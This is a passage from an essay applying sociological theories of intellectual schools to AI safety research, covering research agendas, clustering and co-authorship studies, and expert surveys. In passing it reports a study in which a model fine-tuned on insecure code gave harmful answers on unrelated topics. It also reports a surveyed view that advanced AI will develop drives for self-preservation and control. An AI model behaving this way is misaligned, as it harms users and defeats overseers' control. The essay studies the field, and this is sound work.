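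Lundberg mainly objects that Collins never shows the mechanism at work. The theory depends on philosophers seeking emotional energy in face-to-face meetings, yet the book has no detailed study of such meetings from letters, diaries or conference records. Collins says the records are too thin. Lundberg replies that Collins himself describes plenty of material on networks and individual lives from the eighteenth century onwards. He adds that other theories, such as Pierre Bourdieu's account of rivals competing for position in a field, can explain the competition equally well. Goodman (2001), in *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies says about sociological theory*, similarly finds the large-scale account of conflict valuable but the treatment of emotions vague.

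This objection weakens Collins's explanation more than his count, since there could still be three to six schools even if emotional energy has nothing to do with it. But without a tested mechanism, there is less reason to expect the same number in a field that differs from the ones he studied. *The Curious Historical Determinism of Randall Collins* (2003), by a sociologist and a philosopher, also challenges his search for patterns that hold everywhere.

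Other critics complain that he leaves out the ideas. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared the book to a learned work on opera by a man deaf from birth. The reviewer agreed that philosophers want fame, but added that they also believe their opponents are wrong. If people sometimes change their minds because of a good argument, a school could disappear even if it had money, pupils and a place among the three to six. That seems most likely in fields where an experiment can show that one side was mistaken.

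Lamont (2001), in *Three questions for a big book*, says that Collins neglects how the size of a field affects the law. Collins lists 430 philosophers in modern Europe between 1600 and 1900, or about 48 in each of nine generations. Many more people must have been writing philosophy, but his lists include only those who mattered to later historians. A field with several thousand active researchers could have enough pupils for ten schools, but it might still end up with five if nobody can follow more than a few rivals. Collins's evidence doesn't show which is more likely, because none of his communities was that large.

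## How to tell a school from an agenda

Counting the schools in AI safety first requires a way to recognise one. Collins's method is mostly to wait, since he requires a school to keep reproducing itself for more than thirty years. Other sociologists and historians have studied much younger research groups, and some of the signs they looked for appear within a few years.

### Schools, coherent groups and movements

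The sociologist Edward Tiryakian's *Sociology, Schools in* distinguishes strong schools from weak ones, whose members need never have met. A strong school has a central figure, or sometimes several, who works out the basic principles, and students who apply them to new subjects. Members cite one another heavily and help one another get grants, jobs and places to publish. One example is the group around Émile Durkheim in France. Durkheim taught at the Sorbonne, his group had its own journal, and students such as Marcel Mauss and Maurice Halbwachs later found posts. The group insisted that individual motives, such as economic interest, could not explain social life.

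Tiryakian also points out that some of the most important sociologists, including Max Weber, founded no school. A famous researcher with an original theory is therefore not enough to make a school.

Nicholas Mullins and Belver Griffith argued in 1972 that scientific change mostly comes from "coherent groups", which *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes as small, emotionally intense and in constant contact. Mullins thought a successful group goes through four stages, which Harvey sets out in *Social Research Glossary* (2012). At first, people with a similar outlook work on similar problems, often without knowing each other. Then pairs and trios start talking regularly and take on students. In the third stage they form what Mullins calls a cluster, usually at least three people with doctorates, plus students, in one or a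 few places. By then, members and outsiders often have a name for the group. In the fourth stage it becomes a specialty, when institutions regularly train and recruit people for it. Mullins thought most groups never affect the course of science.

An observer can check these stages by asking who talks to whom, who writes papers together, who shares a laboratory and who trained whom. But a specialty isn't necessarily a school, because it may have no rivals. Hackett and colleagues say the members of a typical specialty debate and then gradually agree on problems, definitions and findings.

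Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought schools were defined by disagreement. In *Research Schools and Their Histories*, Servos (1993) recounts that Kuhn first thought schools existed only before scientists in a field agreed on its fundamentals. He later accepted that mature sciences have a few schools, which approach the same subject from "incompatible viewpoints", but thought their competition usually ended quickly.

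Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, writing about newcomers who challenge an established field, define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other researchers (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014). In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel explains that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that the ideas that succeed are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. A movement needs opponents, as a school does, but those opponents may be a whole discipline rather than a rival group. A movement also lasts only a limited time, and it doesn't need to leave a chain of teachers and pupils.

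### Five criteria

These accounts suggest five things to look for:

1. a premise that rivals deny
2. named opponents
3. leaders who train successors
4. survival after the founder or founding organisation leaves
5. membership that is hard to combine with a rival's

A school is set apart by a premise that matters to its work and that other researchers dispute. Two groups that work on different things but don't disagree are only two specialties. Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from models, for example, assume that some knowledge is dangerous, but hardly anyone denies this, so the assumption can't make them a school.

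An observer should also look for opponents, because a premise can be open to dispute without anyone disputing it. An opponent can be a clearly described position rather than a person. The best evidence is what the members themselves write, since outsiders have often used "school" as an insult. The chemist Henry Armstrong did so when he complained that Wilhelm Ostwald's followers regarded unbelievers as "heretics worthy of the stake". Servos found many such remarks from the decades around 1900.

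Training turns a group of allies into a chain of teachers and pupils. A successor is someone who defends the group's premise and has begun to teach it to others, whatever their job title. Readers and admirers don't count, and neither do pupils who have given up the premise. Mullins noted that Talcott Parsons taught both Robert Bellah, who stayed close to his approach, and Harold Garfinkel, who founded a very different one. In AI safety, much of the teaching takes place in company teams and short mentoring programmes, so successors can't be identified by their doctorates.

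Collins's threshold of thirty years would rule out every group in a field this young, so the test used here is whether a group survives its founder's departure. This test is easier to pass, because a group that outlasts its founder by two years and then collapses still qualifies. It can also give a false positive when work has no founder to lose, since the survival of that work isn't evidence of loyalty to a position.

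Exclusive membership is the hardest of the five to defend. In the sociologist Diana Crane's very strict version, members of a school accept their leader's ideas uncritically, reject outside judgement and may start a journal to avoid hostile referees. She called teachers and students who were open to criticism "solidarity groups" instead. By her standard AI safety might have no schools, but neither would much of the philosophy that Collins studied, where pupils often attacked their teachers. It is more useful to require only that a person can't easily defend the positions of two schools at once.

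A group that meets all five criteria is a school in Collins's sense, or will be if it lasts. No group counts as a school without both a disputed premise and successors, however well it meets the other criteria.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the criteria to six agendas. The numbers are counts of the outputs that Arb Research lists for each agenda in its 2025 review, and the other entries are judgements based on public information.

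| Agenda | Outputs | Premise that rivals deny | Named opponents | Trains successors | Survived a departure | Hard to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 18 | Optional | No | Trains staff | No founder to lose | No |
| Anthropic's circuits work | Part of 33 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Changed company with its leader | Partly |
| Agent foundations | 10 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
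| Heuristic explanations | 5 | Yes | Few | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 6 | Yes | Yes | None known | Untested | Mostly |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | No | No | No | Spread beyond its founders | No |

Iterative alignment as a whole is an agenda and not a school, though there could be a school within it. It has no leader, and its 500 or more full-time-equivalent staff mostly work at the AI companies. Critics say these people assume that developers who keep correcting a model's behaviour will be able to keep up as models become more capable. But an engineer can do the job well without believing this, because the company needs a well-behaved model either way. New staff learn a technique and don't have to defend a doctrine or refute anyone. It isn't known how many of the 500 would defend the assumption if asked, or how many would say they work on alignment, and people dispute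 whether the work counts as alignment at all.

Chris Olah leads Anthropic's circuits work. He began it at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic, which he helped to found, so the work has survived a change of company but has not yet had to continue without him. Its premise is that people can take a network apart and understand how its pieces produce its behaviour. Many researchers outside Anthropic have taken up the idea. One of them, Neel Nanda, worked under Olah at Anthropic and later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and his colleagues then argued for a "pragmatic" approach, which gives up on a complete account. Collins would expect an able pupil to depart from his teacher's approach in this way.

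The circuits work isn't a clear case of a school, because its researchers and the pragmatists may not be rivals. A researcher can look for circuits and also use simple tools on urgent problems, and it isn't clear whether Olah's group regards the pragmatists as opponents or as colleagues with different priorities. The case for two schools would be much stronger if the two sides began to train their students to reject each other's work.

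Agent foundations comes closest to being a school. It developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and where researchers such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski joined him. They hold that nobody can safely build a very powerful system without a much better theory of what an agent is. They therefore disagree with anyone who expects to align such systems by trial and error, and have argued the point for years.

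In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. Work on agent foundations continued without MIRI, and no one person now leads it. Arb Research's survey lists ten outputs from this work for 2025. It lists three related agendas separately: tiling agents, which concerns systems that modify themselves; natural abstractions, a theory of how concepts form; and the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. These three have another twenty outputs in total, though some papers may be counted more than once. If all four agendas are branches of one school, the survey lists that school four times. But they may be separate efforts by people who all prefer to work mathematically.

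Training is the weak point in the case for calling agent foundations a school. When Luke Muehlhauser was running MIRI, he interviewed Frickel about how intellectual movements succeed, and raised the proposition that they do better with places where they can keep in touch with potential recruits. Agent foundations has forums, workshops and mentoring programmes, but apparently no institution that regularly trains and hires people for it. In Mullins's terms, it is still a dispersed cluster. Nobody knows yet whether its current students will find paid positions and take on students of their own.

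Heuristic explanations is the project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its researchers want to define exactly what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, have computers find such explanations, and use them to predict when an unusual input will make the network do something extreme. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. The agenda has continued under Jacob Hilton, and all five listed outputs came out after Christiano left.

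ARC's researchers mostly present their work as an unsolved mathematical problem, not as a refutation of anyone. Somebody who thinks an explanation is useless unless a person can understand it would disagree with them, but there is little sign of a continuing dispute. ARC is a good example of what Griffith and Mullins called a coherent group. It isn't clear whether anyone would continue the work if ARC closed, or whether the people it has hired will train others.

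Brain-like AGI safety has nearly the opposite profile. Steven Byrnes has worked on it for years, and most readers still associate it with him. He expects dangerous future systems to learn in a way that resembles the human brain, and he wants to find out how the brain produces social and moral instincts so that engineers could build something similar. He has written detailed replies to people who disagree, including Yann LeCun, whose proposed design he thinks has an unsolved alignment problem. Most people who train language models would have to change many of their views before they could join him.

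So Byrnes's agenda has a clear doctrine and clear opponents, but no known successors. Others have commented on the work and used parts of it, and some may have committed to it without saying so publicly. Unless others take it up as their own, it will probably end when Byrnes stops working on it, much as Weber's sociology remained important without becoming a school.

Research on emergent misalignment began in February 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Other groups quickly repeated and extended the experiment, and by the end of November the review listed 17 outputs. Evans's group was the first in the area but doesn't direct the others. The groups mostly accept the result and are trying to explain it, so they have no disputed premise or common opponent.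 Kuhn and Collins thought successful sciences usually work this way. Why the effect happens is still unclear, and schools could form around rival explanations if experiments fail to settle the question.

An agenda's size is a poor guide to whether it is a school. Iterative alignment is the largest of these agendas but meets none of the important criteria, while agent foundations, with a small fraction of its staff, most resembles a school. Strong opinions are not enough either, because by that test brain-like AGI safety, one man's research programme, would count as a school.

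### Researchers with several agendas

If a researcher can belong to only one school, the criterion doesn't work well for people who work on several agendas. Arb Research's overlapping tree allows for such people, and some of the field's best-known researchers have moved between approaches that look like rivals.

Christiano is the hardest case because he helped to create both the most practical agenda in the table and one of the most theoretical. Before he founded ARC, he worked at OpenAI, where he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. It became a standard technique in iterative alignment. Christiano considered the two agendas compatible because he thought the training method was a useful early step that would not be enough for much more capable systems.

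Christiano's career shows that someone can do two kinds of work without holding two positions. Iterative alignment becomes a rival to theory only when somebody claims that it will be enough, and he didn't claim that. An observer should therefore ask what people are prepared to defend, rather than count the entries that list their names.

Even in this form, the criterion works less well in AI safety than in ancient philosophy. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so a researcher can reasonably divide their time between an approach that would work if it's easy and one that would be needed if it's hard. A Stoic could hardly have hedged by also living as an Epicurean. Researchers who hedge may take both premises seriously without being committed to either. If many do, the field could have sharp disagreements in its published arguments but few people who belong to one side.

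An older example is the chemist August Kekulé, who started as a pupil of Justus Liebig, learned from three other masters, and concluded that he "no longer belonged to any school". Mullins thought that having several short commitments was typical of researchers in areas that had not yet formed tight groups. Frequent movement between agendas is therefore some evidence that most of them are not schools. But a group with a disputed premise and successors can still be a school, because a few people can move between two schools without dissolving either.

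### One community, drawn from several

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, makes the ease of movement less surprising. They studied four places where the community forms and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one around a few ideas, including effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally) and the study of risks to human survival.

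The four activities support one another. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads the same books and forums as its other members, chooses a career based on them, and then builds language models at a company while reading safety papers in the evenings. People like this carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Money also helped the community grow, especially in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund made large grants. The fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that soon went bankrupt.

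The ethnography thus describes one community, judged by its values and institutions. People who have read the same books and forums can switch agendas more easily. They can also argue productively, whereas people who mean different things by "alignment" will mostly misunderstand each other.

The ethnographers set out to explain what holds the community together, so their paper is a good source on what members share but a poor one on their disagreements. It also doesn't examine in depth the researchers who work on AI's present-day harms, a field usually called AI ethics, though it notes that commentators often present the two groups as opponents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) finds that the two literatures are largely separate, with few papers in between.

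A talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes research in progress, also by Ahmed and colleagues, on the working practices of people in alignment, which it calls a "sub-field" of AI safety. Differences between agendas should be easier to see in daily work, because two people who read the same forum may still train their students to do very different things.

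## Groups found in papers and co-author networks

Suppose one team publishes a paper on sparse coding, and another publishes a paper arguing that sparse coding doesn't work. A program that sorts papers by vocabulary will probably put the two together because they use many of the same words, and a program that follows citations may do so because the second paper cites the first. A program that follows co-authorship will keep them apart if the teams have never worked together, but it would do that even if the teams agreed about everything.

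Shared words show a common topic, citations show attention, and co-authorship shows collaboration. A school must also have opposition, which these data can't show unless someone separates hostile citations from friendly ones. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety. Several researchers have divided the field using data of these kinds without that separation, and they report between two and eight groups.

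### Five clusters in the alignment literature

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected existing work on alignment, partly because newcomers found the field hard to enter. They used SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts would get similar lists. They then grouped the lists with k-means, which produces as many clusters as the user requests.

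Kirchner and colleagues sorted the texts into five clusters. To pick that number, they plotted how much of the variation among the texts was left unexplained by different numbers of clusters. Each extra cluster explains a little more, so people usually stop where the improvement becomes small, but they can reasonably disagree about where that is. Kirchner and colleagues admit that their choice had a "subjective component".

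Later readers can easily miss this. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that Kirchner and colleagues "discover five clusters in the alignment literature". The clusters are:

- agent alignment, about systems trained to carry out complex actions
- theoretical foundations
- tool alignment, about systems that don't act as agents, such as classifiers and language models
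- AI governance
- value alignment, about finding out what people prefer and stopping systems from acting against it

Five is within Collins's range, but these clusters are topics rather than schools. Tool alignment alone includes interpretability, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and methods for supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Kirchner and colleagues say that two texts in the same cluster need not share a method or an agenda. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the cluster sizes add up to 3,201 but its table of articles has 2,845. The study dates from June 2022, so it doesn't cover later work such as research on emergent misalignment.

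### Four clusters in peer-reviewed work

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, and followed references from eleven influential papers to find more. They screened almost 2,800 papers and kept 383. They then used a program called VOSviewer to map the terms in the titles and abstracts, linking any two terms that appeared in the same paper.

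The map shows four clusters of terms. The largest is about people, health and society, and includes terms such as trust and accountability. Another is about safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error without breaking certain constraints. A third is about supervised learning, mainly classification, and the fourth is about adversarial attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

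The four clusters group words rather than papers or people. A paper on protecting a hospital's image classifier from attack could easily use terms from three of them. So the map doesn't show that the field has four groups of researchers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't claim that it does. They use it to argue that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering and isn't only about threats to human survival.

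The search terms partly determined that conclusion. Every paper found in the databases had to match a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics. The most frequent risk in the final collection was noise and outliers in data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the theoretical work appears. The collection includes a few papers on the theory of rational agents, but they don't form a separate cluster.

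The two studies therefore have little in common beyond a cluster about society and another about agents. This is mostly because they cover different papers, and the overlap would probably still be small if both had used the same number of clusters.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (July 2026) looks at alignment alone. It divides 497 papers into 206 purely technical ones and 291 "sociotechnical" ones, which also consider the people and institutions around a system. It sorts abstracts into topics by their distinctive words, with the number of topics again set in advance. People also read the papers to label what each was trying to align a system with, and they marked 69 "underspecified" because they couldn't find a clear answer. A program that compares vocabulary is unlikely to identify a paper's aim when human readers can't.

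### Why topics don't match agendas

Sorting thousands of links by hand is slow, so Arb Research tried automated clustering, but "it wasn't very good", according to *Methodology*. The team also asked a language model to revise their taxonomy to fit the papers they had collected, again with poor results. They are considering more specialised tools.

The team doesn't say what was wrong, but its definition of an agenda suggests an explanation. Papers can belong together because they share a method, an aim or a group of people, and a program that reads text mostly detects topics and methods. It would probably split up the work on unlearning, which uses many techniques, and merge lie detection with the extraction of latent knowledge, because both use the same technique. A reader would group AE Studio's three papers together only if they knew where the papers came from.

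Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. In a set of 3.58 million scientific papers, he linked any two if one cited the other, they shared at least three references, or at least three later papers cited both. A program divided this network into about 73,000 sub-fields, and then into about 329,000 smaller groups, which he calls research agendas. Groups with more than one paper average 19 papers, close to the size of many entries in Arb Research's review.

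Yoo then took each paper in a large sample and looked at the ten others with the most similar text. Depending on which of four language models measured the similarity, 45–52% of those ten came from the same sub-field, but only 15–21% from the same agenda. This is still far better than chance, which would give less than 0.05%. The weakest model was SPECTER2, the successor to the one Kirchner and colleagues used.

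But Yoo's agendas are themselves clusters, which he compared with human judgement by reading 16 examples. They also come from journals and conferences in eight sciences, so nobody knows how well the result applies to a field where much of the debate happens on forums. The study makes the failure of Arb Research's clustering less surprising, but it doesn't prove that the team's own categories are right. If the team judged the clusters by how closely they resembled its own list, a poor result would only show that the clusters differed from the list.

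Citations might be a better guide to agendas than text. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups publications by their citation links, made by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (working out what people want a system to do), and found eight clusters with a significant amount of it. They chose the three areas in advance, so the eight clusters aren't a count for the whole field.

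A person has to interpret the clusters. The current version of the map also uses text similarity, and the *Documentation* from ETO, the observatory that publishes it, warns that an expert might sometimes group the papers differently. *SotA Lens* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing scientific literature, likewise says that the reviewer has to look at typical papers in a citation cluster and decide whether it is a method, an area of application, a historical period or an accident of the search, a list that doesn't include schools of thought.

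### Collaboration between safety and ethics

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. In a co-author network, a simple measure of it is the share of collaborations in which both authors belong to the same group. But this share also depends on the groups' sizes.

Suppose a conference has 80 safety authors and 20 ethics authors, and they choose their collaborators at random. About 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) will be two safety authors, and about 4% (0.2 × 0.2) will be two ethics authors. So about 68% of collaborations will stay within a group even though nobody prefers their own side, and a real figure of 70% would be little evidence of a preference. With 50 authors in each group, chance would give only about 50%, and 70% would suggest a strong preference.

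Roytburg and Beck Miller measured homophily in *Mind the Gap!* (December 2025). They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They call a paper "pure" safety if it matches only safety terms, "pure" ethics if it matches only ethics terms, and "mixed" if it matches both. They label authors the same way, based on all their papers. The terms can be rather arbitrary. For example, "human feedback" is a safety term, while "human-in-the-loop" is an ethics term.

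They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were pure safety and 1,003 were pure ethics, a 55% to 45% split. If these authors paired at random, about 51% of collaborations (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within one group, so group sizes alone can't explain the 83.1%.

It isn't clear exactly what the 83.1% measures. Of the network's 4,564 authors, 2,328 are mixed, just over half. By the paper's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written anything together, because the joint paper would have to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms. Yet Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors. These two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every author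 belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned the mixed authors to a side for this calculation, but they don't explain how.

The method also makes co-authors look alike. If two people write a paper about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules, the paper moves both their scores towards safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors to see what would happen if labels had nothing to do with collaboration, but this doesn't remove the similarity that a shared paper creates. The separation between the two groups is probably real, but 83.1% likely exaggerates it.

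The paper's other main finding is that a few authors provide most of the links between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of them. They conclude that the connection is fragile. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the top 5% still appeared in 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

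The distances between authors also show a less dramatic split. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% for random labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is 15.0%, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Even a perfect measure of collaboration wouldn't show whether the two sides disagree. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc (who works at Arb Research) and Bagiński (2026) say that the study "does not and cannot" show whether the ideals behind the two bodies of research are in tension, though they mistakenly describe it as a study of citations. They argue for a conflict on other grounds. Someone worried about misinformation may want models to make fewer factual errors, while someone worried about AI takeover may object that this makes the models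 more capable without making them safer. Jha and colleagues propose experiments to find out whether such conflicts are common, which is still an open question.

Safety and ethics could be rivals in one attention space or occupy two separate spaces. Collins's test is whether people bother to refute each other, which they can do for years without co-authoring a paper. There is some evidence that safety and ethics researchers do refute each other. Roytburg and Miller describe the "distraction argument" that worrying about human extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

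### Inside technical AI safety

No published citation or co-authorship study from 2026 seems to have looked for rival groups within technical AI safety. The closest thing is *What holds AI safety together?*, an undated forum post by social science doctoral students at Columbia University. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network, so a chain of co-authors links almost any two of them. Authors in universities and in companies form distinct clusters within it, and the large AI companies mostly work on their own. People who have had more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the authors, but over 60% of those who most often connect others. The students call the field a "trading zone", where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

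That description is plausible, but the connected network is weak evidence for it. The papers average more than nine authors each, so a few people who have worked on several papers can connect hundreds of others who have never met. One network can also contain rival schools, since the philosophers Collins studied often had personal links to the people they attacked.

The students chose the papers by hand, using reading lists and forums to find the ones practitioners consider canonical. One commenter thought 200 papers were too few and pointed out that MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185. Such programmes use mentors who work at companies and universities, and their fellows may list their own university as their affiliation. The students agreed that this could make universities look more central than they are. They planned to compare their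 results with a larger collection of papers.

They studied how institutions work together, so they didn't test any particular intellectual division. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) argues that one such division exists between behavioural work, which studies what systems do, and representational work, which studies what goes on inside them. This is close to Arb Research's distinction between black-box and white-box safety. A co-author network could show whether the two kinds of researcher work together, but not whether they think each other's work is worthwhile.

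### A study that could find schools

A better study would start by recording who supervised whose doctorate, who mentored whom in programmes such as MATS, and who trained new staff in company teams. Published papers often don't show these ties, so the researchers would have to use programme records and ask people directly. They could then draw provisional groups from these ties alone.

Next, they would read the passages where members of these groups cite one another, including those in forum posts, and mark each as support, attack or neutral use. Two people should do this independently, because academic criticism is often polite and easy to miss. The Columbia students decided against using citations partly because it's hard to tell what a citation means. Reading the passages is slow but can resolve much of this ambiguity. The people doing this could start with the critiques that Arb Research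 has already collected.

They would also need to note what each criticism is about, because only criticism of a method's premise is evidence of a rival school. An example is the claim that no amount of sparse coding will make a powerful system safe. Someone who says that a sparse coding experiment used the wrong baseline may be trying to improve the method.

Suppose mentoring ties produce two groups of equal size, and their members publish 100 attacks on the premises of researchers in either group. If membership had no effect on whom people attack, about 50 attacks would cross between the groups. If 90 did, the groups would look very much like rivals. If the number was close to 50, they would probably be two circles of friends with the same mixture of opinions. Prominent researchers attract more attacks, so a fair test would compare the result with shuffled networks in which everyone makes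 and receives the same number of attacks as before. It would also draw the groups without using the attacks, because groups based on attacks would be bound to attack each other.

Tracking people who move between organisations would help to distinguish a school from an employer. Chris Olah continued his work on circuits after changing companies, so it evidently didn't depend on one of them. A map of mentoring ties would put Neel Nanda, now at a different company, in Olah's group, and the coded citations would show how far he has moved away from it. With a few hundred careers like these, the researchers could check whether people who change jobs keep defending their teachers' premises or adopt those of their new colleagues.

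The study would have to run for years, because a pupil counts as a successor only after starting to teach. But the first results could come fairly soon, since programmes like MATS have already trained several cohorts and some former fellows may now be mentors. The study would also miss arguments made in private documents and company meetings.

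## Groups defined by belief and by self-description

A co-author network can't show what people think, so several writers have grouped people in AI by what they believe or say. This produces camps and clusters, but it can't identify schools because nobody asked those people who their teachers were.

### Two clusters in a survey of AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The 111 people who replied (about 10%) rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements, including that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

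Field looked for statements that the same people tended to accept, and described two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Supporters of the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

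These are clusters of statements, and the people didn't divide so neatly. Field linked two beliefs on his diagram if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, answers to one question explain only about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in answers to the other. At least 20% of respondents must also have accepted parts of both views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those two answers don't necessarily conflict, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

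Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample. The occupation percentages fit 86 answers better than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers, but this group's average scores fit a group of seven. Most of them came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This is some evidence that safety researchers worry more about these risks than others in AI, but seven people are far too few to show how safety researchers divide among themselves.

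### Five groups on Twitter

In 2025 a participant in a fellowship on AI and human reasoning tried to group people by what they wrote in public. He started with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and used data on who followed whom to find other influential people who often discussed AI. He left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. For the top 740 or so accounts he collected up to 1,000 recent tweets each, about 400,000 in total. A language model summarised each person's views, and he then clustered the summaries into five groups:

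- a "pragmatic safety establishment", which thinks people can build AGI safely with good institutions and technical safeguards
- people who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone by default
- people who want to reach AGI by scaling up models as fast as possible
- supporters of open-source AI
- sceptics who doubt that today's models will lead to AGI and care more about present harms

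Five is again within Collins's range, but only the first two are clearly groups within AI safety. The other three are positions on AI in general, and the last is close to the AI ethics side of the divide that co-authorship studies have measured.

The method could also have made the groups look more distinct than they are. A language model is trained on a lot of text about "doomers" and "accelerationists", so it may describe a person with mixed opinions as one or the other, and the clustering step does not use the original tweets. One of the people behind the project described it as quick and exploratory, and not rigorous enough for firm conclusions.

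### From Orthodox and Reform to Camp A and Camp B

People in the field have also divided it into groups themselves, usually two. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, divided people worried about AI into Orthodox and Reform and contrasted them on eight points. By his description, the Orthodox feared a sudden takeover by a misaligned system and saw little use in safety research on existing models. Reform people expected trouble to build slowly and thought existing models were one of the few ways to test ideas about safety.

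One reader agreed with six of the statements on one side and two on the other. Eight two-way choices allow 256 combinations of answers, of which only one is purely Orthodox and one purely Reform. If most people's answers were as mixed as that reader's, the two names would describe the ends of a range, and few people would fit either.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to superintelligence, divided the AI safety community differently in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025). His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Tegmark says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

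Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023 people from both camps signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it would be safe and the public wanted it. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did.

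Whether someone signed shows less than this suggests, because people refused for very different reasons. Someone at OpenAI objected in the comments that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another commenter had signed in 2023 and liked the new statement's first condition, but wouldn't make progress depend on public approval, since the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Sorting people by signature would put all three in Camp A, although the third agrees with Camp B.

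Some members of Camp B never want anyone to build superintelligence, while others would accept it once it was safe. Several commenters thought the disagreement made no practical difference yet, because both sides want the race to stop first. One said that the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, which differ on this point, were "on exactly the same team", at least from PauseAI's perspective.

### Whether naming the sides creates them

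One commenter thought Tegmark had identified a real difference but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence". If people must choose a side, they may adopt its other opinions and stop considering views that fit neither side. Another replied, in effect, that the sides already existed. People who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it had incompatible goals, and the shared label of AI safety had hidden this.

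Both could be right. People may have long disagreed about racing but only recently started attaching other opinions to that disagreement. A survey that asked the same people several questions each year could test this. If the labels are having an effect, people's other answers should become easier to predict from their view on racing.

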